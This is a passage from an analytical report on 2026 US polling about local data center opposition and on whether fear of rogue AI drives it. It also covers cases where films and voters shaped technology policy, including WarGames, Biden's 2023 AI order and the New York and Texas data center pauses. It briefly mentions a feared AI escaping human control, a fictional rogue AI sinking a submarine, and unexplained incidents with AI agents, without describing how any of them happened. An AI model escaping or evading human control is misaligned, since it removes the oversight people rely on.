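| Local jobs | 15% | 20% | 24% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 16% | 21% |

Some of the change may come from people hearing about data centers for the first time. If everyone had heard of them by August, and the newly aware had the same mix of opinions as the rest, the figures for the environment and energy costs would have risen about as much as they did without anyone changing their mind. But many people were still unfamiliar with data centers in August, so new awareness can't explain the whole change. Even if everyone had heard of them, it would explain much less than the full increase for quality of life, which was the largest.

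One poll doesn't fit this trend. In June, 38% of people surveyed by Milltown said they would support a data center near their home and 34% said they would oppose it, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). The Annenberg center found far more opposition at about the same time, so the gap must come from the questions or the samples. The trend is still well established because the Annenberg center and Pew each compared their own results over time.

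### The reasons people give

Opponents talk mainly about water and electricity. When Gallup asked people in April to explain their position in their own words, half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centers use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, such as noise. About a fifth mentioned traffic, land use and other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned costs, including higher utility bills. According to Jones, most of the remaining opposition came from concerns about AI.

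The University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) found similar answers in June among more than 3,200 adults, 65% of whom opposed a local data center. Opponents most often wrote "water", "resources" and "environment", while supporters most often wrote "jobs", "community" and "future".

On Reddit, too, the most common arguments against data centers are about resources. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, used a language model to sort 798 posts by their stance on data centers, and other software to group the opposing arguments. Resource use made up 42.8% of those arguments, disputes over siting and secrecy 34.2%, political opposition 13%, and the accountability of politicians and companies 8%. None of the four groups is about AI escaping control.

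The sorting rules helped put resource concerns first. The researchers told the model to count any post that expressed concern about water, electricity, cost or health as opposition, but gave it no such rule for posts saying that a data center might help someone build a dangerous AI. Given the survey answers, resource concerns would probably have come first anyway, but their exact share means little.

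The writer Andy Masley reviewed the polling and concluded that the backlash is not simply about skepticism toward AI or distrust of large technology companies, according to TechSpot's *Data center backlash isn't about AI, it's about who pays the bills* (2026). The open answers give that conclusion some support, but people tend to give the reason that comes to mind first or sounds most sensible to a stranger, so someone who is uneasy about AI in general may find it easier to complain about water.

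AI seemed to matter more when the Virginia researchers gave people a list of five possible factors: quality of life, the local economy, the environment, local resources and the development of AI. Nearly 80% of opponents, and a similar share of supporters, said that all five had influenced their judgment, so at least that many in each group gave AI some weight. But it is easy to agree that a factor mattered, and the question doesn't show which one would have been enough by itself. Together, the two results suggest that AI is rarely the first reason people think of, but that few would deny it played a part.

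Opponents' stated reasons may also be sincere but mistaken. Garimella, who has studied the subject for almost a year, argues in *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash* (2026) that data centers did not raise electricity bills through 2024 and lowered them in some places. Construction has accelerated since then, so people who expect higher bills may turn out to be right. But if Garimella's account is correct, many opponents based their view of electricity prices on something other than their own past bills.

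### Factories, warehouses and landfills

*On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), published by Harvard's Salata Institute, reports a survey in which Ansolabehere asked 1,000 people about each of four kinds of project in their area. He converted their answers to a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Data centers scored 0.51, compared with 0.37 for petrochemical plants, 0.57 for car factories and 0.61 for online retailers' warehouses. People evidently saw data centers as fairly ordinary industrial projects at the time.

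Two-thirds of respondents thought a data center would raise electricity prices and 58% thought it would increase pollution, but nearly two-thirds expected long-term jobs. People who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. That relationship shrank by about half after Ansolabehere accounted for expected pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor.

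That finding does not rule out fear of AI as a reason for opposition. "Quality of life" can mean noise, traffic, jobs or whether a place feels pleasant, and a person who dislikes a project for any reason, including fear of AI, is likely to say that it would make life worse. Ansolabehere's five factors did not include any views of AI, so his analysis could not have detected the influence of those views.

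The Virginia institute later ran an experiment on this question, described in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026). Researchers randomly assigned 809 American adults to consider one of four facilities within ten miles of their home: a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. Each person saw only one, so nobody rated a data center lower just because a warehouse was on the same list.

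The Virginia researchers found that people liked warehouses most and landfills least, and preferred a nuclear plant to a data center. In a March Gallup poll, too, more people opposed a local data center (71%) than a local nuclear plant (53%). When the Virginia researchers asked who would benefit from each facility, data centers scored lowest on benefits to the town but nearly as high as nuclear plants on benefits to the country. They were the only facility that people expected to bring greater benefits farther from home.

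The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes from these results that people judge a landfill, a warehouse or a nuclear plant by its own merits, but that in judging a data center they are "passing judgment on the AI industry at large". Maura Austin, one of the researchers, was more cautious in Kutner (2026), *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*: "We think people are channeling that resistance into data centers."

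The experiment supports only part of this. Random assignment shows that people react differently to a data center and a warehouse, but not why. A data center is more closely connected with AI, uses more electricity and provides fewer permanent jobs, and any of these could explain the different reactions. To isolate the role of AI, researchers could describe the same building to everyone and randomly vary whether it would train AI models or store hospital records. They could vary the number of jobs separately.

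Several of the results fit the ordinary explanation, NIMBYism (from "not in my backyard"), in which residents object to living with the downsides of something that benefits people elsewhere. Willingness to accept a facility depended largely on whether people expected it to help their town. When they wrote down their thoughts, a third of the people assigned a warehouse mentioned jobs, always favorably. Only 15% of those assigned a data center mentioned jobs, and a fifth of those comments were skeptical. With about 200 people in each group, the gap is too large to be due to chance, although the skeptical comments came from only about six people.

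The written thoughts are also evidence against fear of rogue AI as a major motive. People judged nuclear plants by their safety and risk, but data centers mainly by what the town would gain. If many people had feared rogue AI, safety should have been prominent in their thoughts about data centers too.

The best support for the researchers' conclusion comes from questions about the companies. People rated data center developers as the most opportunistic of the four builders, meaning the most willing to break promises or harm the community to get ahead. Warehouse builders got the best ratings, even though warehouses bring to mind Amazon, another technology giant, so general hostility to large technology companies can't explain the result. Distrust of AI companies could explain it, but so could a simpler tendency to assume the worst of whoever proposes a project that seems to offer no benefit.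 Cole notes that low trust and low expected benefits go together, but the researchers didn't randomly vary either one, so they can't tell which came first.

### Steady views of AI

Views of AI did not worsen as opposition to data centers rose, as they should have if growing fear of AI had caused the rise. In the Annenberg surveys, the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years was 42% in the spring and 39% in the summer, a difference that could be due to chance. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI also barely changed, from 65% to 68%.

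The comparison is unusually good because most respondents were the same people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 1,241 people took part both times. Among them, opposition to local data centers rose by 12.5 points (9 to 16 with the margin of error), so a change in who answered can't explain the increase.

Views of AI could have contributed to the rise in opposition even if they stayed the same. Suppose the roughly 40% of Americans who expected AI to harm the country first connected this with data centers in the spring, and opposition among them then rose from 60% to 90%. Total opposition would rise by 0.4 × 30 = 12 points, about what the center found, without anyone becoming more pessimistic about AI.

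Comparing people by how much they use AI gives a rough test of this idea. In the summer, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. If pessimists had accounted for the whole rise, opposition should have grown by about 16 points among non-users and 9 among heavy users. It grew by 11 points among non-users and 12 among heavy users. The groups are too small for the test to be conclusive, and the center's tables don't directly compare pessimists' and optimists' answers about data centers, which would be much more informative.

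The center reports that using AI did not predict opposition, either at the time or later. This might seem to rule out worry about AI as a cause, since people who use AI are generally less negative about it. But they are only less negative about some things, as the summer results show:

| Summer 2026 | Never used AI in the past month | Used it lightly | Used it heavily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose a data center in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |
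| Expect AI to be bad for the United States | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Expect AI to be bad for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Expect AI to be bad for the environment | 54% | 47% | 46% |
| Expect AI to be bad for privacy | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users are much more optimistic about AI's effect on the country, but they are as worried about jobs and privacy as everyone else. A person could use a chatbot daily, expect it to put a neighbor out of work, and oppose a data center for that reason. The lack of a relationship between AI use and opposition is therefore good evidence that general optimism about AI doesn't make people welcome a data center, but it doesn't show that opponents have no worries about AI. None of these questions was about losing control of AI, so the results provide little evidence about that fear.

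A mid-June poll for Fox News had different results. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports that 54% of voters who used AI at least weekly favored building data centers, as did 68% of those who considered AI innovative. These were among the few groups in favor. The conflict may be partly due to location, if Fox asked about building data centers in general. The Annenberg center asked about "your area", and people who value AI may want more data centers, but not near their own homes. The Fox result also shows that views on hardware can correlate with opinions of AI itself, not just with use of it. The correlation doesn't show that those opinions shape views on hardware, and considering AI "innovative" doesn't mean believing it is safe.

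The Annenberg survey's timing also limits what it can show about rogue AI. Interviews ended on July 19, so the survey could have caught only the beginning of the public reaction to that summer's incidents. Opposition had already risen between March and July, so most of that increase had causes other than the news about AI agents that followed.

### A data center with AI rules

Another way to separate people's motives is to find out what would change their minds. The remedies differ, as this table illustrates:

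| Reason for opposing a data center | What might win the person over |
|---|---|
| Noise, water use or higher bills | A different design, or compensation |
| Few local jobs | A commitment to hire residents |
| Distrust of the developer | Enforceable promises, or another owner |
| Fear that AI will replace workers | Retraining, or limits on how employers use AI |
| Fear that AI will escape human control | Safety rules for the models it trains and runs |

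The AI Policy Institute tested something close to the last two remedies in its June survey of likely voters. When asked to choose between allowing data centers in their community with no new rules on AI and not allowing them at all, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. When the first option instead made the data centers' AI systems subject to "guardrails", support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose to allow them.

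Detailed tables from the AI Policy Institute (2026) show that the same 1,007 people answered both questions, so the 19-point fall doesn't come from comparing different samples. At least 19% of respondents must have stopped choosing the ban when the alternative changed. But because everyone saw both questions, they could notice the change and adjust their answers to it. Randomly assigning each person only one of the questions would have avoided this problem.

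The result is some of the best evidence that AI matters to opponents, because the guardrails applied to AI systems and not to the building. They would not make a data center quieter or reduce its water use. Local concerns alone therefore can't easily explain the fall in opposition, unless people assumed that a company under strict AI rules would also be a better neighbor.

This doesn't show that people were afraid of rogue AI, because the possible guardrails included job protections, such as retraining, and safety, security and transparency measures, as well as measures against extreme risks. Someone worried about unemployment had as much reason to accept the offer as someone worried about extinction, and transparency rules would appeal to people who distrust the companies. The institute would have learned more by randomly assigning each person to see only one of these protections.

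The institute's other results allow a rough check. If fear of AI was the main reason people dropped the ban, guardrails should have changed more minds in groups that are more worried about AI. They did not:

| Group of likely voters | More concerned than excited about AI | Prefer a ban to no AI rules | Prefer a ban to guardrails | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 34 | 41% | 49% | 27% | 22 points |
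| Aged 65 and over | 73% | 65% | 43% | 22 points |
| Men | 47% | 51% | 33% | 18 points |
| Women | 65% | 62% | 43% | 19 points |

Groups that worry more about AI favor a ban more, whichever alternative they see. This is consistent with a link between concern and opposition, but it could have other causes. The link would be easier to judge by comparing worried and unworried individuals. The institute could do this because it asked the same people about both AI and a ban, but its published tables break down the answers only by characteristics such as party, age and education. The Annenberg center, whose panel is a random sample rather than a group of volunteers, found the opposite age pattern, with opposition at 70% among adults under 30 and 57% among those 65 and older.

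Two other explanations for the fall don't depend on any particular fear. The first question forced people to choose between extremes, since the data center came with no additional regulation of AI producers and with users responsible for all illegal activity. The second included an obvious compromise, and many people prefer a compromise whatever the subject. A version offering rules on water and electricity instead of AI would show how much of the 19-point fall comes from having rules of any kind. The questions also came near the end of a long survey that had already mentioned bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which may have made rules on AI seem more urgent than they would to someone thinking about a building site.

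The AI Policy Institute's press release *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) overstates the result. It claims that guardrails turn majority opposition into "majority support", but 47% is not a majority. The 73% figure comes from a third question, which let people choose between a data center with guardrails and one without them, but not a ban. With every protection on the list, nearly four in ten still wanted no new data center in their community.

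### Compensation and local costs

In its June survey, the Virginia institute asked the 2,642 people who did not support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would persuade them to support one. The median answer was $10,000. About 22% said they would need more than $1 million.

The median suggests that many opponents see data centers as a bad deal and could be compensated for it. This fits more easily with concern about local effects than with fear of human extinction. Someone who believes that data centers will help cause extinction would have little reason to sell their support for the price of a used car, though they might reasonably take the money if they thought a single building made no difference to the outcome.

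The people who wanted more than $1 million are harder to interpret. Some may have moral objections to AI, and others may value the view from their home. Answers about hypothetical payments are also unreliable, because a person who has never considered selling their support has to make up a number, and no company is going to pay it. The median answer rose with income, to $50,000 among people with household incomes above $150,000, as we would expect if people were judging how much the money would matter to them.

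People worry both that a data center will employ few people and that the AI it runs will replace workers in other workplaces. Most polls don't separate these worries, though the Virginia experiment measured the first through people's comments on jobs. The share who told Pew that data centers were mostly bad for local jobs rose from 15% to 24%, but people giving that answer may have had either worry in mind.

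### The wrong question for rogue AI

Nearly all these polls measure views on a data center in the respondent's own area. They are useful for studying local politics but poorly suited to detecting fear of rogue AI. Noise from a data center mainly affects its neighbors, but a model that escapes control could do harm from anywhere. Someone who fears such a model would want a national or international limit, because building the data center two states away would not make them safer.

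In Milltown's June poll, 34% of respondents opposed a data center near their home, while 49% supported a moratorium on building new ones and 16% opposed a moratorium. If people were concerned only about local harms, we might expect more opposition to a nearby project than support for a moratorium. Respondents seem to have a broader concern, perhaps that the industry is growing too fast. However, a pause is easier to support than a permanent refusal, and a third of respondents had no clear view on the moratorium.

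Opponents also don't usually live near a data center. Only 8% of those in Milltown's poll knew of one near their home, according to Axios. Garimella similarly argues that the backlash isn't ordinary NIMBYism, because people oppose data centers whether or not they live near one, and attributes it to a lack of jobs, distrust of the industry, and doubt that AI is worth the cost. This is plausible, but living far from existing data centers doesn't rule out NIMBYism, because respondents were imagining a new one nearby and could object to the noise they expected from it.

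Public First, a polling company, found much less support for data centers in the United States than in other countries, according to *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development*, a press release from ITIF, a technology think tank. People around the world have seen *The Terminator*, so films like it are unlikely to explain the difference. Local electricity prices, the amount of construction and national politics are more plausible explanations.

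The data can separate some motives better than others. General pessimism about AI stayed level while opposition to local data centers rose, so the two are clearly different. The Virginia experiment also separates dislike of data centers from dislike of everything connected with large technology companies. No poll described here separates fear of rogue AI from fear of unemployment, or distrust of developers from a belief that they bring few benefits. Fear of rogue AI has the least direct evidence as a motive, partly because hardly anyone asked about it in a way that would reveal it.

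### News exposure

Since few opponents know of a data center near their home, most must have learned about data centers from other people or from the media. Pew's January survey comes closest to measuring this. Among people who had heard or read a lot about data centers, 67% said the centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. The figures were 63% and 48% for the environment, and 51% and 35% for quality of life.

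This pattern would appear if critical news coverage made people more negative, or if people who already disliked data centers paid more attention to stories about them. Pew asked how much people had "heard or read", which includes conversations as well as news, and didn't ask whether the stories concerned water, electricity or dangerous AI. People who had heard a lot were also more negative about local jobs (26% compared with 16%) and tax revenue (23% compared with 13%), so any effect wasn't limited to environmental concerns.

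The Annenberg center asked people how much they had heard, read or seen about AI in general. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount was 78% in the spring and 76% in the summer, so opposition rose while reported exposure to AI did not. News about data centers in particular may have increased, but the question didn't measure that. The center's published tables also don't show whether people who had heard more about AI were more likely to oppose a data center.

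In June, the polling company Verasight asked one sample of people how often they had seen news about AI and how concerned they were about the health effects of AI data centers. *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (Verasight, 2026) reports that about 68% had seen AI news at least weekly and 54% were worried about health effects. Comparing the worries of frequent and infrequent news readers would test whether seeing AI news correlates with concern about data centers. However, people who saw AI news weekly may have been reading about new products rather than AI's dangers.

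The posts people see online may not be typical of what most people post. Koyama and colleagues found that posts against data centers outnumbered posts in favor by 2.6 to 1, but attracted 8.5 times as many comments. Posts with emotional or provocative political language drew the most engagement, while technical concerns about water and power were scattered through less active discussions. A casual reader could therefore see the dispute as more political than the arguments themselves are. The researchers did not test whether such readers become more opposed to data centers.

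In an experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, good news about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation. This makes it plausible that stories about AI's use of water and electricity affect policy views even when they don't mention rogue AI. But the experiment measured support for regulating AI, which is different from opposition to a data center. A reader could learn that AI helps reduce emissions, become less interested in regulating it, and still not want a data center next door.

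## Cases in which films, headlines or public opinion reached policymakers

A film or news story could influence AI hardware policy without changing public opinion, if it impresses the official who makes the decision. Polls can't detect this influence, so the evidence comes from cases in which someone recorded what an official had watched or heard before acting. How much a case proves depends on who reported it, whether documents support the account, and what other reasons the official had for the decision.

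### *WarGames* and the 1984 directive

President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David the night after it opened on June 3, 1983, according to *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016). In the film, a teenager hacks into a computer at NORAD, the military command that watches North American airspace, and nearly sets off a nuclear war.

Four days later, Reagan described the plot to cabinet members and congressmen at a White House meeting. None of them had seen the film. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* recounts that he asked whether something like this could really happen. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was there. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* quotes the reply from a week later: "the problem is much worse than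 you think." According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, the review led to NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of telecommunications and "automated information systems". Reagan signed it in September 1984.

The evidence for the first steps is good. The War Zone links the date of the screening to the Reagan Library's list of films the president watched, and Kaplan drew on interviews. But New America, The War Zone and the Modern War Institute all rely on Kaplan's research, so their agreement adds little evidence. MEL Magazine interviewed people who had watched the film with Reagan, but decades later, when the story was already well known.

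It is harder to show that the film caused the directive. Officials told the president within a week that the problem was worse than he feared, so they must already have known something about it. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had warned about the security of networked computers in 1967, and the film's screenwriters consulted him. The film may therefore have brought an old expert warning to a president who hadn't heard it. Later in the summer of 1983, the press reported that young hackers from Milwaukee had broken into a computer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which gave officials a real incident to worry about.

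Kaplan writes that the film "directly influenced" policy. This claim is well supported if it means the film prompted the review. The government might still have issued a similar directive without the film, perhaps a few years later.

Reagan also took only one of the film's possible lessons when he asked whether someone could break in. In *WarGames*, the military has handed control of its missiles to a computer that can't tell a game from a war, which is much closer to AI risk than hacking is. The directive dealt with protecting computers and communications and did not limit who could buy or build a computer.

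### *Mission: Impossible* and the 2023 executive order

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. According to an Associated Press report that Fortune (2023) published that day, Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David one weekend with Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff. The film's villain, a rogue AI called the Entity, sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about."

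Reed is a good witness to the screening because he was there. But he didn't say that the film led to the order, and his remark doesn't rule out that Biden was already worried. Other outlets strengthened the claim as they repeated it. Two days later, a separate Fortune (2023) article said that the film "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. The A.V. Club's headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission*, goes further, although the article quotes Reed's actual words.

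Biden had many other reasons to act. The Independent reports that he met his science advisers twice to discuss AI, raised it at two cabinet meetings and questioned technology executives about it. Popverse notes that the order took months to prepare and that the date of the screening is unclear. The film opened in American cinemas on July 12, 2023, and the White House announced on July 21 that it was developing an executive order, so the work had probably begun before Biden saw the film. The evidence that the film contributed to the order is weak because it consists of one offhand remark by an aide.

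### The compute clause

Even if the film added to Biden's worry, it can't easily explain the order's hardware rules. Developers had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and share the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies also had to report any cluster of networked machines in one data center that could in theory do 10^20 operations a second.

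If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second at its peak, a cluster of that size needs 10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips. At full speed, it would reach 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or just under 12 days. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the 10^26 threshold. Whoever chose the threshold evidently wanted to exempt existing models and cover the next generation.

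Nothing in the film suggests a rule like this. Its heroes chase the two halves of a key that could give someone control of the Entity. The key is closer to an off switch, which the order didn't require. The idea of counting operations must have come from people who understood how companies train models. A worried president may have made his staff more willing to impose duties on companies, but Reed's remark doesn't link the film to any particular clause.

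President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, but California's SB 53 uses the same 10^26 figure.

### Voters and the data center pauses

The influence of public opinion is much better documented for the data center pauses that the governors of New York and Texas ordered in 2026. Both governors were running for re-election. That summer, 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed local data centers, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, so a governor of either party had something to gain by acting.

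Before ordering a one-year moratorium on large data centers, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, had said that municipalities should handle the issue (Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*). In a June poll by the Siena Research Institute, 46% of New Yorkers thought a one-year moratorium would be good for the state and 21% thought it would be bad (Rockland County Business Journal's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium On Large Data Centers*). Hochul signed the order three weeks after the poll ended.

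New York's legislature had already passed a moratorium bill when Governor Hochul ordered a pause on large data centers. Her office said she acted by order to meet residents' concerns more quickly (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). Officials' staff rarely say so directly that public concern affected the timing of a decision. Hochul expected the pause to last about a year, but the law firm Foley & Lardner (2026) notes that the order has no fixed deadline.

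In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, said in November 2025 that he wanted the state to become an "epicenter of AI development". E&E News' *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold* called what he did the next summer a "striking reversal". He acted in several steps:

- On June 10, he told regulators to make data centers pay for the electric infrastructure they need (Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans From Data Center* (2026)).
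- On August 3, he ordered an audit of planned data centers and said none could move forward until it was complete.
- On September 21, he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers, as rapid construction was angering Texas communities (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*).
- By November 18, the agency had resumed its reviews, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026).

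The pause on environmental permits began six weeks before the November 3 election and ended about two weeks after it. The timing suggests that Abbott was responding to voters. However, he had said from the start that permits would resume once the audits were finished, and the audits may have finished in November.

The Texas measures also had less effect than the word "moratorium" implies. The August order could delay about 300 large data centers but didn't cover many others, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). Two advocacy groups counted 35 permitting actions by Texas regulators in the weeks after Abbott ordered a moratorium, as Baddour (2026) reports in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*.

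Abbott also had a practical reason to act. Projects had asked to connect more than 474 gigawatts to the Texas grid, over five times its record peak demand, and data centers accounted for about 90% of the new requests. Any governor would have had to respond to that much demand, whatever voters thought. Public pressure therefore convincingly explains when and how publicly the two governors acted, but it may not be the only reason they acted.

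### Whether the governors cited AI risk

Press reports of Hochul's announcement quote her on utility bills, water, land, noise and the electric grid, but not on dangers from AI itself. "Progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill," she said, as quoted in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (King, 2026). In Texas, the press release *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) lists what developers must disclose: public subsidies, electricity, water, effects on neighbors, and ownership. Developers don't have to say which AI models a data center will train or run.

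The New York order's scope also fits these local concerns. It covers large centers that store data, provide cloud computing or deliver content for other companies, and exempts those built for research, education, manufacturing or medical care. A center that streams films would therefore face the same pause as one that trains AI models, while a university could build a large center for AI research.

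Fear of AI may still have had some influence. Both governors were using powers over permits and the electric grid, and an environmental review has little to do with whether a model might escape human control. Residents who fear AI may also sign the same petition as residents who fear higher bills, and a governor can't easily tell them apart. The timing does count against the Hugging Face breach as the original cause, because the breach happened in July, after New York's legislature had passed its bill and Abbott had issued his first directive.

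A rule adopted because of water and electricity can limit computing power by accident. The 38-megawatt data center in the earlier worked example is too small to fall under Hochul's order, but the legislature's bill would stop a company from building it because the bill pauses centers of 20 megawatts or more. Dalban reported that upstate residents and environmental advocates were urging Hochul to sign the bill in early December.

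### What local officials thought about AI

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from American counties, cities and townships, one in spring 2022 and the other in May and June 2023. About 500 officials took part each time.

| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI (all officials) | 56% | 74% |
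| The government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| The government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

The changes are far too large to be due to chance. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. In May 2023, around the time of the second, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Officials could have become more worried because of these headlines or because they had tried a chatbot themselves. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences.

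In the survey, Democrats and Republicans expected similar harms from AI, but Democrats were consistently more supportive of rules. Two equally worried officials may therefore vote differently on a rule because they disagree about what government should do.

The harms that officials most often expected were more surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%). Of the survey's policies that Hatz and colleagues summarize, the only one about hardware was a subsidy for making chips and advanced AI hardware in the United States, which would increase the supply of computing power. The results therefore provide little evidence about support for limits on computing power.

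Most officials (57%) thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to do so. Three years later, local governments had more than 300 data center moratoriums in force. Many of the officials who voted on them probably thought they were deciding about land and water rather than AI.

### How often does this happen?

A well-documented case such as *WarGames* shows that a film can affect technology policy, but not how often films do, because people record cases only when something interesting happened. The Reagans watched hundreds of films at Camp David. New America describes *WarGames* as one of several examples of science fiction influencing policy in the Reagan years, but even several would be a small share of those screenings.

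The people who tell these stories may also prefer a good anecdote to an accurate explanation. An aide who describes the president watching a Tom Cruise film will get more attention than one who describes two meetings with a science council, even if the meetings had more effect.

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after the Hugging Face breach. The news may have prompted the bill, but lawmakers sometimes have a proposal ready and wait for an event that will draw attention to it. In that case, the breach would explain when the bill was introduced and perhaps its chances of passing, but not its contents.

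The data center cases are easier to compare because many states faced similar pressure at the same time. Lawmakers in 15 states were considering bans in 2026, according to Hughes, and none had taken effect by July 1. Maine's legislature approved a moratorium in April, three months before Hochul signed her order, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.
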